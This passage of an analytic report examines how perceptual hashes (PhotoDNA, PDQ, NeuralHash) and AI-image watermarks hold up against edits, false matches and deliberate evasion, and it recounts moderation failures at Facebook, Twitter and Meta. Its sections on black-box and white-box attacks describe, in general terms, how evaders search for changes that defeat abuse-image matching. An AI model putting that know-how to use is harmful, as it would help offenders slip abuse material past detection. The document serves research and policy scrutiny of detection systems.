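PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, divides a picture into squares. According to Ofcom, it records roughly how sharply light turns to dark in each square. The resulting fingerprint is 1,152 bits long. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so outside researchers generally use leaked code. To compare two fingerprints, they usually treat each as a list of numbers and measure the straight-line distance between the lists, so PhotoDNA's thresholds are not comparable with PDQ's.

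NeuralHash uses a neural network instead of hand-written rules. Apple introduced it in 2021 to look for known child abuse images among users' photos, but withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and described how it works. The software resizes a picture to 360 × 360 pixels, and the network turns it into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. The software also stores 96 planes that cut through this space, and each bit of the fingerprint records which side of one plane the point is on.

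The network trains on pairs of pictures, each an original and an edited copy, and learns to place the two close together and different pictures far apart. So a learned hash also depends on a list of edits, namely those used in training. Apple did not publish its list. Struppek and colleagues suspected that it consisted mainly of colour changes, because NeuralHash was more robust to many of those than to changes of position.

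Researchers applied ordinary edits to 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and measured how many bits of each picture's NeuralHash changed. Unrelated pictures differ in about half of their bits. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the bits. Rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5%, and rotating it by 32 degrees changed more than 30%. Flipping it horizontally changed 29%, and flipping it vertically changed 37%. Changing the saturation altered only 1% to 2% of the bits, but doubling the contrast altered about 37%. PDQ's median step would offset much of the effect of a contrast change, but NeuralHash has no such step and depends on what its network has learned.

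Learned hashes do seem to survive cropping better. When McKeown and Buchanan trimmed 5% from every side of their images, about 6% of NeuralHash's bits changed, compared with 33% of PDQ's. But NeuralHash has only 96 bits, so 6% is about 6 bits, and the closest pair of different photographs in their sample was 5 bits apart. A threshold loose enough to match the average cropped image to its original would also have matched those two photographs.

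Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, compared all three functions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They edited the pictures with random levels of compression, scaling and rotation, and a vignette filter, which darkens the corners. The table gives the share of pictures for which more than 10% of the hash's bits changed.

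| Function | Compression | Resizing | Vignette filter | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 3% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PDQ | 0% | 27% | 88% | 100% |
| NeuralHash | 0% | 22% | 96% | 100% |

Madden and colleagues mainly used a much looser standard, under which an edit defeats the hash only if it changes more than 30% of the bits. All three functions survived every compression and resizing test by that standard. But PDQ's recommended threshold of 31 bits is 12% of the fingerprint, so the table is a better guide to what a platform using PDQ would miss. The 99% figure for resizing probably exaggerates the problem for PhotoDNA, whose hash is a list of numbers. Counting changed bits is a crude way to compare such lists, because going from 127 to 128 changes the number by only one but flips eight bits.

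A vignette leaves the scene recognisable but often defeats PDQ, because it changes the broad pattern of light and dark that PDQ measures. PDQ's own blurring step removes most of the effect of a slight blur. The word "filtering" on a list could cover both edits, even though they affect PDQ very differently.

### False matches among faces

Newer results concern false matches as much as misses. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for different pictures with the same fingerprint. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and, for comparison, a set of pictures without people. They did not attempt the separate attack of altering pictures to force a match.

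NeuralHash has 2^96 possible fingerprints. If all were equally likely, the first accidental repeat should come after roughly 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion, because N pictures form about N²/2 pairs. Among the faces, it came after about 2^16 pictures, or 70,000. The full set contained 12 such collisions. The pictures without people produced none.

Part of the explanation is that some bits favor one value for faces. Of the 96 bits, 30 were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. If bit i is 1 with probability p_i, two pictures agree on it with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², which is smallest when p_i is ½. But this imbalance lowers the expected figure only from 2^48 to about 2^43.5, so most of the gap must come from bits that vary together. When the researchers compared bits two at a time, 14% of the pairs were clearly related for faces, against 0.2% for pictures without people. NeuralHash's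 96 bits distinguished faces about as well as 31 independent bits would.

Blurring made the collisions more frequent. When all the pictures were heavily blurred, the first collision came after about 3,000 faces, and there were 270 in total. Blur is usually on a list of meaning-preserving transformations because a matcher should still find the blurred copy. But blurring also removes details that distinguish one picture from another, so it can cause false matches as well as misses.

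NeuralHash also missed many pairs that the researchers thought should match. The face collection contained at least 4,629 duplicates or very similar pictures, and NeuralHash gave different fingerprints for about two-thirds of them. That rate overstates how badly a working system would do, because the researchers counted only identical fingerprints as matches, while Apple's documents suggest that near matches would also count. The similar pictures also included some photos of a celebrity in nearly the same pose, which are not copies under the strict same-source definition.

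Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel then ran the same faces through PhotoDNA at two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. Microsoft does not disclose the threshold it uses.

| PhotoDNA threshold | Correct matches | Misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3,506 | 24% | 1 |
| 175 | 3,800 | 18% | 32 |

Loosening the threshold from 150 to 175 added 294 true matches and 31 false ones in a collection full of duplicates. On a platform where almost no uploads are copies of known material, the same change would add far fewer true matches for each false one.

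The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to testimony by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, who did not explain in it how he had arrived at the number. They conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher. However, they count the share of pictures that have a false match anywhere in the collection, which grows with the collection's size. Their 202,599 faces make about 20 billion pairs, so one false match at the stricter threshold is a rate of about 1 in 20 billion comparisons. That is not far from the Commission's figure, if that figure also refers to single comparisons.

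But a platform compares each upload with every fingerprint in its database. With five million entries, a false-match rate of 1 in 20 billion per comparison becomes about 1 in 4,000 per upload, or about 1 in 130 at the looser threshold. These are rough estimates, since the first depends on a single false match and both assume that the uploads and the database resemble frontal portraits of celebrities. The researchers could not get access to real abuse material to check that assumption. Apple planned a further safeguard against false matches for NeuralHash. Its engineers said that an account would need about 30 matches before anyone reviewed it.

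Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, according to the paper. It had updated the NeuralHash model on Macs around the end of 2023 without saying why. The new version produced as many false collisions as the old one on clear faces and more on blurred ones.

A better hash function would help, but platforms can't switch easily. Ofcom points out that nobody knows how to convert a database of fingerprints from one function to another. Switching means hashing the original pictures again, and most companies may not keep the originals of illegal material. Making a matcher survive an edit that a regulator added to its list in one line may therefore require rebuilding the database from scratch.

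## What happens when someone looks for a change that is not on the list?

Trimming 5% from every side of a known image is usually enough to get it past PDQ. Even if a company fixed that problem and its matcher passed a test of every edit on a regulator's list, someone determined to evade it could still look for a change that nobody had tested.

### Sampling and searching

A test of listed edits measures an average pass rate. The tester picks transformations and strengths, applies them to sample pictures and counts how many copies still match. If 3,000 randomly chosen edits all pass, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of edits chosen in the same way would fail.

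An evader doesn't choose edits in that way. Let h be the hash function, d the distance between two fingerprints, t the match threshold, and S(x) the set of all versions of a picture x that still show what the evader wants people to see. The evader needs a picture x′ in S(x) for which

d(h(x′), h(x)) > t.

One such picture is enough, even if almost every other version would match. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of hashes that use neural networks, calls the tester's result "empirical robustness" and contrasts it with certified robustness, a worst-case guarantee.

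The set S(x) is enormous. If each pixel in a small greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels can become up to two steps lighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each pixel has five possible values. That gives 5^4096, or about 10^2863, versions that look practically the same. A test that applies 30 operations at ten strengths each covers only 300 versions.

Adding random noise to the list of tests doesn't help much. Suppose a program adds up the brightness of 1,000 pixels, and noise moves each pixel one step up or down at random. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by about √1000, or 32. If someone moves all the pixels in the same direction, the total changes by 1,000, although each pixel still moves only one step. A matcher can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail on a much fainter change that someone has designed.

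Feedback makes the search practical. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 100 tries. A perceptual hash gives similar feedback because its fingerprint changes gradually as the picture changes. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) suggests that this gradual change may make such hashes inherently vulnerable. Designers can't simply remove the property, because it also lets a hash match a picture that has been compressed.

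### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows how the hash function calculates a fingerprint, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the output. Some black-box attackers see the whole fingerprint, so they can measure how much each attempt changed it. Others learn only whether the picture matched.

Access to the matching software depends partly on where it runs. When a platform hashes uploads on its own servers, outsiders may learn only whether a picture stays up. Under client-side scanning, the software runs on the user's phone before an app encrypts the message, so the phone's owner may be able to run it as often as they like. Much of the research on evasion concerns client-side scanning, which remains controversial. A letter against the scanning of private messages had been signed by 594 researchers as of 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly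 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The researchers argued in part that the detection technology isn't reliable.

### Attacks on PDQ and PhotoDNA

In a study first released in 2021, Jain and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who could see fingerprints, knew the match threshold and could make unlimited queries. They tested PDQ, two versions of the older pHash and two simpler functions, but not PhotoDNA. In ten rounds of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack failed on only one picture, against one of the simpler functions. The altered pictures kept their content, although PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes.

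The study tested PDQ at thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits, far looser than the recommended 31. At 90 bits, a matcher would catch the average copy with 5% trimmed from every side, which plain PDQ misses, but the attack still worked. Jain and colleagues also estimated that, with a database of 100,000 pictures, a threshold of 90 would wrongly flag about 1.6 billion of the 4.5 billion images that people then shared on WhatsApp each day.

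They also considered adding the altered pictures to the database. For each of 100 originals they produced 50 altered versions, whose fingerprints differed from one another by about the match threshold, so adding one version would often fail to catch the next. A regulator who extends a list one edit at a time has the same problem, except that here the attacker can produce new entries automatically.

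*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to PhotoDNA, using a copy of the software that had leaked two years earlier. The attacker learned only whether two pictures matched. The researchers altered a photograph of a boat until it no longer matched the original at their estimated threshold, and it still looked like the same photograph. It was fairly clear even when its fingerprint was more than twice the threshold distance from the original's. Evasion was therefore possible with very little feedback, but the paper gives no success rate for it. Its best-known figures, 90% for PhotoDNA and 100% for PDQ, are for a different attack, altering a harmless picture to match a chosen fingerprint.

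Later attacks needed less computing. In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported evading each of pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash separately on all 50 pictures they tried. To force a false match with PhotoDNA, they needed half an hour on an ordinary computer processor, while Prokos and colleagues needed four hours on a graphics card. But the new attack altered the pictures more than twice as much, by the measure in their comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between visual quality and effectiveness.

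All the PhotoDNA attacks up to this point treated the function as a black box. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The researchers used it to make pictures that looked identical to the originals but had distant fingerprints, and to force false matches. Their attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

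Deryck and colleagues' results show that PhotoDNA is unreliable against people who want to evade it and know how. Their conclusion that it is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content" is too broad if it includes people who repost a file unchanged, because those copies still match.

According to a March 2026 report in the trade publication CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The report did not specify which ones, for safety reasons. In their separate paper on accidental false matches, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and say that their PhotoDNA results, which concern ordinary pictures rather than evasion, hold for the deployed version.

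### Are the attacks realistic?

Madden and colleagues disagree with much of this literature, arguing that earlier researchers allowed attackers too many queries and too much distortion, and that the deployed hashes are fairly robust under realistic limits. They tested black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture, and limited how much the picture could change. An attack counted as successful if it changed at least 30% of the fingerprint's bits. The table gives the success rate of their most effective attack on each function, along with results under two easier standards.

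| Function | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |

There is little disagreement about PhotoDNA. The attack succeeded on 92% of pictures even under the strictest standard, which hardly supports the paper's general conclusion that the three functions are robust.

The evasion rate for PDQ depends heavily on what counts as success. Madden and colleagues set the standard at a 30% difference because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than that. But an evader only has to push the altered picture past the match threshold, which for PDQ is about 12% of the bits. The success rate against a platform that uses the recommended setting is therefore between 10% and 64%, and probably nearer the higher figure. A company that read only the 1% result would be much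 too confident in PDQ.

The standard of success doesn't explain why Jain and colleagues got such different results for PDQ. Their loosest threshold required a change of more than 90 bits, or 35%, which is harder to achieve than 30%. They also reported that 73% of attacks stayed within a distortion of 0.10, apparently the same cap that Madden and colleagues used, compared with 1% in Madden and colleagues' study. The biggest remaining difference is the number of queries, which Madden and colleagues put at up to eight million per picture in the earlier study. The two teams also used different search methods, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that limiting queries can protect PDQ.

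The cap on distortion is harder to justify. A value of 0.10 means a typical change of about 25 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. Making every pixel 25 steps darker looks like an ordinary brightness adjustment, while random changes of the same size look like heavy grain, so the number doesn't separate changes that people notice from those they don't. In one of Madden and colleagues' sample pictures, the attack on PDQ reached the 30% mark with a distortion of 0.14, which counted as a failure because it was over the cap. Someone trading abuse images may not care about extra grain, as long as the buyer can still see what the picture shows.

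The definition of success doesn't explain the dispute over forced false matches. Madden and colleagues mainly required the altered picture's fingerprint to differ from the target's in no more than 10% of its bits, but their attacks on PDQ failed on every picture even when they allowed a 40% difference. Prokos and colleagues counted a PDQ match at a distance of 90 bits, or 35%, and succeeded every time. According to Madden and colleagues, however, those attacks used about 600,000 queries and more than four times the distortion that the cap allowed. Prokos and colleagues could also produce identical PDQ fingerprints, but only by adding a lot of visible noise.

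The two sides also differ over what an attacker is likely to know. Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks because companies keep the details of their hash functions private. That reason never applied to PDQ, whose code is public. Secrecy also didn't protect the first version of NeuralHash, which Struppek and colleagues had shown to be vulnerable to white-box attacks. The assumption of secrecy was most reasonable for PhotoDNA, until Deryck and colleagues published their description of it in 2026.

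### Can secrecy and extra checks make up for it?

Platforms can try to make evasion slow, risky and expensive by hiding the hash function, limiting how often anyone can test it and combining it with other checks, but they don't have to make evasion impossible.

Jain and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, which concluded that perceptual hash functions should stay secret. An experiment by Prokos and colleagues gives this some support. They trained one neural network to imitate PhotoDNA and another to imitate PDQ, then altered pictures to try to force false matches in the imitations. None of these pictures fooled the real functions. An attacker without access to the function may therefore have trouble building a substitute. But this was only one attempt, and forcing a match with a chosen fingerprint is harder than avoiding a match.

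Limiting queries also makes sense while the function stays secret. Anyone who tests altered versions of a known abuse image on a live service risks a match each time, and a match can lead to a ban and a report to the police. Few people could make 5,000 attempts under those conditions, let alone millions. But these limits don't affect someone who has a copy of the function, because they can compare pictures privately. They may not know the platform's exact threshold, but Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker can estimate a plausible one, and their attack also worked at very loose thresholds.

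Secrecy is also difficult to restore. A new function would require fingerprinting the original material again, and most companies may not have that material. Jain and colleagues considered a smaller change, in which the platform keeps a PDQ-like design but secretly changes which wave patterns it records. They thought this was unlikely to stop their black-box attack, because the attacker would search against the modified function instead. It could also make ordinary matching worse, since PDQ already uses the most informative patterns.

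Another possibility is to add randomness. Madden and colleagues flipped 10% of the bits in each fingerprint at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to use small differences between fingerprints. The success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27% under the 30% standard, but stayed at 100% under the 10% standard. For PDQ, the success rate fell to zero even under the 10% standard.

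This defence could seriously impair ordinary matching. Flipping 10% of PDQ's bits changes about 26 of them, which is most of the 31-bit threshold, even if nobody has edited the picture. A Windows thumbnail's fingerprint, which normally differs from the original's by about 18 bits, would then differ by about 40 and no longer match. A platform could avoid this by using the clean fingerprints for its own comparisons and adding noise only to those that outsiders can see.

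Using several hash functions together should also help, because an evader would need one altered picture that gets past all of them. But the benefit can't be estimated by multiplying their failure rates. Two functions that each miss 5% of ordinary edited copies would together miss 0.25% if their failures were independent, but they aren't independent when an evader can look for a change that defeats both. That change may have to be more visible. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of hash, but they attacked each one separately and did not measure how much protection the combination would give. If a match with any one function is enough to flag a picture, each added function also adds its own false matches.

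Human review doesn't reduce this kind of evasion, because moderators see only what the system flags.

Supporters of hash matching often point out that it is one of several safeguards. Sexton (2026) makes this argument in *Separating fact from fiction*. He is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. He compares detection tools to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes matter less when the slices are stacked. Besides hash matching, these tools include classifiers for previously unknown abuse images and detection of signs of grooming in a user's behaviour. He also writes that PhotoDNA can recognise images that people have modified to evade detection, which is true of many simple modifications but not of the ones in the 2026 attacks.

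This is a reasonable argument, especially for the behavioural signals, which wouldn't change when someone alters a picture's pixels. But Sexton gives no figures for how many evasive uploads the other layers catch. The attack studies tested hash functions without those layers and didn't measure how many real offenders use such attacks. Sexton notes that some abuse images have been constantly re-uploaded for decades, and hash matching remains useful against copies that nobody has carefully disguised.

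## Where has matching failed on real platforms?

A platform has to choose a hash function, what goes into its database, and what happens after a match. The last two choices can be wrong even when the software works. The documented failures include altered copies that got through, identical images that were treated differently, and near-identical files that should have been judged differently. Companies publish little about these failures, so most of the evidence comes from one notorious attack, outside researchers, journalists and users' appeals, and it shows more about how matching fails than about how often.

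### Altered copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 an attacker broadcast live on Facebook as he shot people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed the video after about 4,000 views, according to its first detailed statement, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). It then hashed the original so that its systems could find similar copies, but a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy hosted elsewhere.

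In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but the other 300,000 or so appeared on the site first. Matching stopped about 80% of the copies Facebook found that day. The true share was probably lower, because the total leaves out any copies it missed. The share was probably lower still for altered copies, since unaltered ones are the easiest to match.

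Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, counted more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attack video. Some people filmed a television or computer screen with a phone. Others recorded their own screens, and many copies showed the browser toolbar from one such recording. Websites looking for traffic re-cut the video and saved it in new formats. One group kept uploading versions they had edited to defeat Facebook's detection.

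A longer list of edits might have helped with the copies that people altered by accident. Screen recordings and filmed screens are predictable, and the European Code now lists filming a screen as typical processing for watermarks. If Facebook's engineers had tested for both, they might have known about the weakness before the attack. But they would still have needed software that could match these copies, because a toolbar works much like a border, and PDQ handles borders badly. A longer list would have helped less against the group trying to evade detection.

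Facebook also added the variants it found to its database, which meant listing altered copies instead of edits. It used experimental audio matching to find videos that looked too different to match but had the same soundtrack. This can help because filming a screen at an angle distorts the picture much more than the sound. However, audio matching fails if someone mutes the video or a newsreader talks over it, and it needs its own list of harmless edits, such as changes of pitch and speed.

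Facebook shared the 800 or so variants through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database of hashes. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items in the database at the end of 2025. Of those hashes, 90,772 were labelled Christchurch. Almost seven years after the attack, this was the second most common label for a particular attack, after a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India. The number of versions of the video can't be worked out from the hash count, because each item has about six hashes on average and the label can cover other material by the attacker.

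The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) had already given the number of distinct items as 408,000. Members may have added more hashes of existing items, or removals may have offset additions. These figures measure the size of the database, not the share of altered copies it catches. Coverage is also incomplete. X, a founding member as Twitter, left in 2025, and only some of the 39 remaining members have connected their systems to the database or are doing so. GIFCT planned for a members' group to look at audio analysis in 2026, seven years after Facebook resorted to it.

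Shared databases also can't detect material that nobody has seen before. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which maintains a similar list for child abuse images, assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025. Its *All-time hash data* classes 317,101 of them as new. A matcher could not have found those before the IWF assessed them, however many edits it tolerated.

### One image, with and without a warning

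Platforms also use matching to attach warnings. In 2020 Meta AI described a system that found near-duplicates of images fact-checkers had rated misleading, so that Facebook could label them all. One such image may have thousands or millions of copies.

Twitter also put warning labels on misleading posts around the 2020 US presidential election, but it applied them unevenly. *PIXELMOD*, by Paudel, Ling and colleagues, gives the example of three tweets that contained an identical false map, which showed Donald Trump winning 410 electoral votes. Only one of the tweets had a label.

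To find out how common this was, the researchers built a searchable index of 19.7 million images from tweets. They also collected 4,267 images from tweets that Twitter had labelled. Some of these were irrelevant, such as a cartoon frog above a false claim, where Twitter had presumably labelled the tweet for its words. The researchers checked the images by hand and kept 959 that were themselves misleading about the election.

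Their program, PIXELMOD, searched the index for images whose PDQ fingerprints differed from one of the 959 by at most 90 bits, instead of the recommended 31. Such a loose search also finds pictures that have the same layout but a different message, so the program read any text in each picture and kept only the pictures whose text overlapped with the original's.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Misleading images used as starting points | 959 |
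| Visually similar images in the index | 50,439 |
| Images left after comparing the text inside them | 40,244 |
| Images left whose tweets had a Twitter label | 2,950 |

Only 7.3% of the tweets had a label, or 7.8% excluding the 2,479 that the researchers could not check.

Paudel and colleagues also tested PIXELMOD's accuracy on 50 of the starting images, for which they had identified 10,387 similar images by hand. PIXELMOD returned 10,172 images, of which 96 were wrong. Twitter had labelled 521 of the 10,387, or about 5%. The reported miss rate is 2.06%, but this seems to count the 96 wrong images as correct finds. Without them, the rate is about 3%. The 10,387 images also came from hash searches, so a copy altered too heavily for those searches to find could not count as a miss. A typical picture with a black border added would fall outside even PIXELMOD's loose threshold.

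The low rate of labelling doesn't prove that Twitter made a mistake with every tweet it left unlabelled. Twitter could reduce a tweet's visibility without labelling it, which outsiders couldn't see. The program also ignored each tweet's text, so its results could include tweets that showed the false map to debunk it.

A longer list of edits would have made little difference. The three electoral maps were identical, so even exact matching would have connected them. For altered copies, the researchers found that plain PDQ with a 32-bit threshold could detect about 80% of the similar images in an earlier test set. Twitter had labelled only a small fraction of the images that standard software could find. It had not explained how it chose which images to label, so the cause may have been a policy decision, a shortage of reviewers or a failure to search for copies at all.

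### Small edits that reverse the verdict

PIXELMOD's text comparison discarded about a fifth of the visually similar images. In one example, the starting image contained the words "Fraud. The Biggest Disgrace In Our History". A search by appearance alone also returned a picture of Fox News projecting a win for Joe Biden, where a warning about false claims of fraud would make no sense. The words that determine whether an image needs the warning may hardly affect its PDQ fingerprint.

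Google lists overlaid text among the edits that a watermark should survive, but a system that labels misinformation would make mistakes if it ignored overlaid text. PIXELMOD did better by ignoring fewer changes. It checked the text separately, so it could use a much looser threshold for the rest of the picture and still return few wrong images.

Changes to a person's body are harder to handle. *Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes AI-altered pictures of celebrities that were spreading on X without the celebrities' consent. Older sexual deepfakes typically put a famous face on a pornographic video, and few viewers believed them. Many of the newer images alter a real photograph, for example by making an actress's red-carpet dress more revealing or exaggerating her figure. The actor Xochitl Gomez published some of the originals next to the fakes. In one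 original she smiles over her shoulder in a parking lot, and in an altered version she appears to be bending over. Maiberg, who regularly covers AI-generated images, doubted that he would have spotted the fakes while scrolling.

A hash matcher is more likely to treat such a pair as copies when the edit is small. A lower neckline changes only a small part of the frame, less than a new pose would, so the two fingerprints could easily be within the threshold. If a moderator banned the version with the lower neckline, the matcher might remove the genuine photograph too, as with the charity's bleach warning. Adding retouching to the list of edits the matcher should ignore would make this more likely.

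A platform could instead list edits that the matcher must not ignore, including any change to someone's body or clothes. That would protect the original photograph, but the platform would still have to decide whether to allow the altered one. A magazine might make the same change with the actress's approval, and comparing the two pictures cannot show whether she consented.

### The same footage in a new context

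The right verdict on a video can change even when the video isn't edited. In March 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at a concert hall in Moscow. Meta's specialists reviewed a video of the attack, apparently filmed by a bystander, and added it to a Media Matching Service bank, a database of known content. The matching software then removed two other users' posts of the same footage within minutes. One user had asked what was happening in Russia and offered prayers, and the other had written that there was no place in the world for terrorism.

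The users appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), a majority of the Board ordered Meta to restore the posts behind a warning screen, because the posts informed people about a major event and the victims were not easily identifiable. A minority would have kept the footage off Facebook to protect the dignity of the victims and their families.

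The software had worked as Meta intended. Meta's rules banned footage of the moment of an attack on visible victims in any context, and it had set the bank to remove every match regardless of the caption. The majority objected to the rule itself. No list of edits could have fixed this, because even a matcher that catches only exact copies would still remove those copies.

A third post included a still image that may have come from the same video. The matcher missed it, for unclear reasons, and the post got about 6,000 views before a human reviewer removed it. Adding "still frames from a video" to the matcher's list might have made Meta more consistent, but in the majority's view it would only have produced another wrong removal.

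Meta has since adopted a policy of removing all such footage for a period after an attack, and later removing only posts that glorify, support or represent the attack or the attackers. The same video with the same caption can therefore be forbidden at first and allowed later. The Board preferred a warning screen, which Meta's banks can apply automatically. Meta said in a January 2025 update to its *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024) that it was still assessing that option and expected to give more details in 2026.

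A blanket ban can be reasonable in an emergency. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even from news reports, so its moderators did not have to judge the purpose of each of 1.5 million copies. But Rosen acknowledged that some people had shared the video to condemn the attack, and a ban on all copies treats them like the attacker's supporters. GIFCT's database leaves more room for judgement because each member company decides what to do when content on its platform matches a shared hash.

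An earlier case shows how much can depend on a few frames or words. The Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023) concerns a video of bodies on a church floor, which an Instagram user posted after terrorists killed at least 40 people in June 2022. One of Meta's banks matched it to a similar video and passed it to a classifier, which added a warning screen. Three days after the attack, Meta added an almost identical video to a second bank, which removed matches immediately, including the user's post.

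Meta later decided that the video in the second bank had never broken its rules, because it showed no "visible innards" and had no sadistic caption. Other footage of the attack did show innards, and Meta's rules required its removal. Trimming the few seconds that showed them could make one of those videos acceptable behind a warning screen, even though trimming would be an obvious entry on a list of harmless video edits.

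The caption also mattered. The user added it while Meta's software was searching for matches. It called the attack "sad" but included hashtags about firearms and airsoft, a game with mock weapons. Meta argued that the hashtags made light of the victims' suffering and kept the post down. The Board's majority disagreed, partly because the user put similar hashtags on many unrelated posts, while a minority agreed that the hashtags appeared sadistic. The dispute was entirely about the caption, which a video hash doesn't include.

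Matching also repeats any mistake in the original verdict on every copy it finds. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a drawing that altered the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating someone on the ground. It was political satire and broke none of Meta's rules, but Meta's reviewers added it to a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. The software then removed copies across Facebook, including one that had been there for 16 months. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case.

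The matcher correctly identified the removed pictures as copies of the cartoon. One that could recognize copies with more kinds of edits would have removed more of them. The remedy was to quickly correct the verdict on the cartoon, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes several ways to do so. One is a "circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement against an item after a few successful appeals. Meta declined to publish error rates for each policy's banks, arguing that the numbers would be misleading out of context. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often such mistakes happen.

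Meta also puts wrongly banned items into "ignore" banks, which prevent its software from removing them again. This protects a harmless picture and its copies, but it relies on the same assumption that similar files should be treated the same way. If the picture were a photograph of an actress on a red carpet, a subtly altered fake could match it and also be protected from removal.

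## Do AI-image detectors and watermarks survive the edits on the list?

A platform can't use hash matching to determine whether a new picture came from a generative model. It has to examine the picture itself, using a detector to look for traces the generator left by accident or a watermark reader to look for a mark added deliberately. Both signals are faint, since neither should be visible to people, and ordinary edits can weaken them.

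### How edits weaken the evidence

Many generators work on a small internal version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging it leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera wouldn't produce. These patterns are mostly in the finest detail, where JPEG compression also saves most of its space. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with Lora-based Pairwise Training*, compare JPEG to a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and removes fine ones. They tested a detector called NPR, which uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels. It classified 92% of unedited pictures correctly, but only 50%, no better than guessing, after compression to JPEG quality 50 out of 100.

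Blurring removes the same fine detail. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared several detectors trained without edited pictures and found that compression and blur impaired detection the most. Resizing recalculates each pixel from its neighbours, which mixes the traces together. Cropping doesn't alter the remaining pixels, but it gives the detector fewer to examine. It can also change the scale of the traces, because many detectors resize every picture to a fixed size before examining it.

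Watermark designers have more control. They can spread the signal across the whole image, put it in patterns that compression tends to keep, and train the software that detects the watermark on edited copies. But the signal has to stay invisible, which limits how strong it can be.

A watermark can survive many crops easily and then fail on a slightly tighter one, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a watermark reader adds up a little evidence from each of n pixels. The watermark's contributions all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to n, while the random contributions from the picture partly cancel out, so their sum grows only as √n. The reader's score is the ratio of the two, so it also grows as √n. Now suppose a full picture scores 8 on average and the detection threshold is 4.75, which an unmarked picture would exceed about once in a million times. A crop that keeps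 half the area scores 8 × √½ ≈ 5.7, still above the threshold, but one that keeps a third scores 8 × √⅓ ≈ 4.6 and falls below it. Real readers are usually neural networks that don't follow this formula exactly, and they also have to work out where the crop came from.

### Meta's cropped pictures

In July 2026, Meta previewed a detection tool alongside its new image generator, Muse Image. The tool reads Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Meta embeds in every picture the generator makes. Meta said on its website that the tool could identify these pictures even after cropping. The Reuters report *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) tested this claim on 40 Muse Image pictures. The tool verified all 40 originals, but it failed on 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to about a third to a half of their original size.

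With only 40 pictures tested, the 22 failures are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 40% to 69% for crops like these. Even 40% is poor for a tool whose maker said it could handle cropping. The tool may also fail on some unedited pictures despite its perfect score on the originals, since a tool with a 7% failure rate would still get all 40 right about one time in 20.

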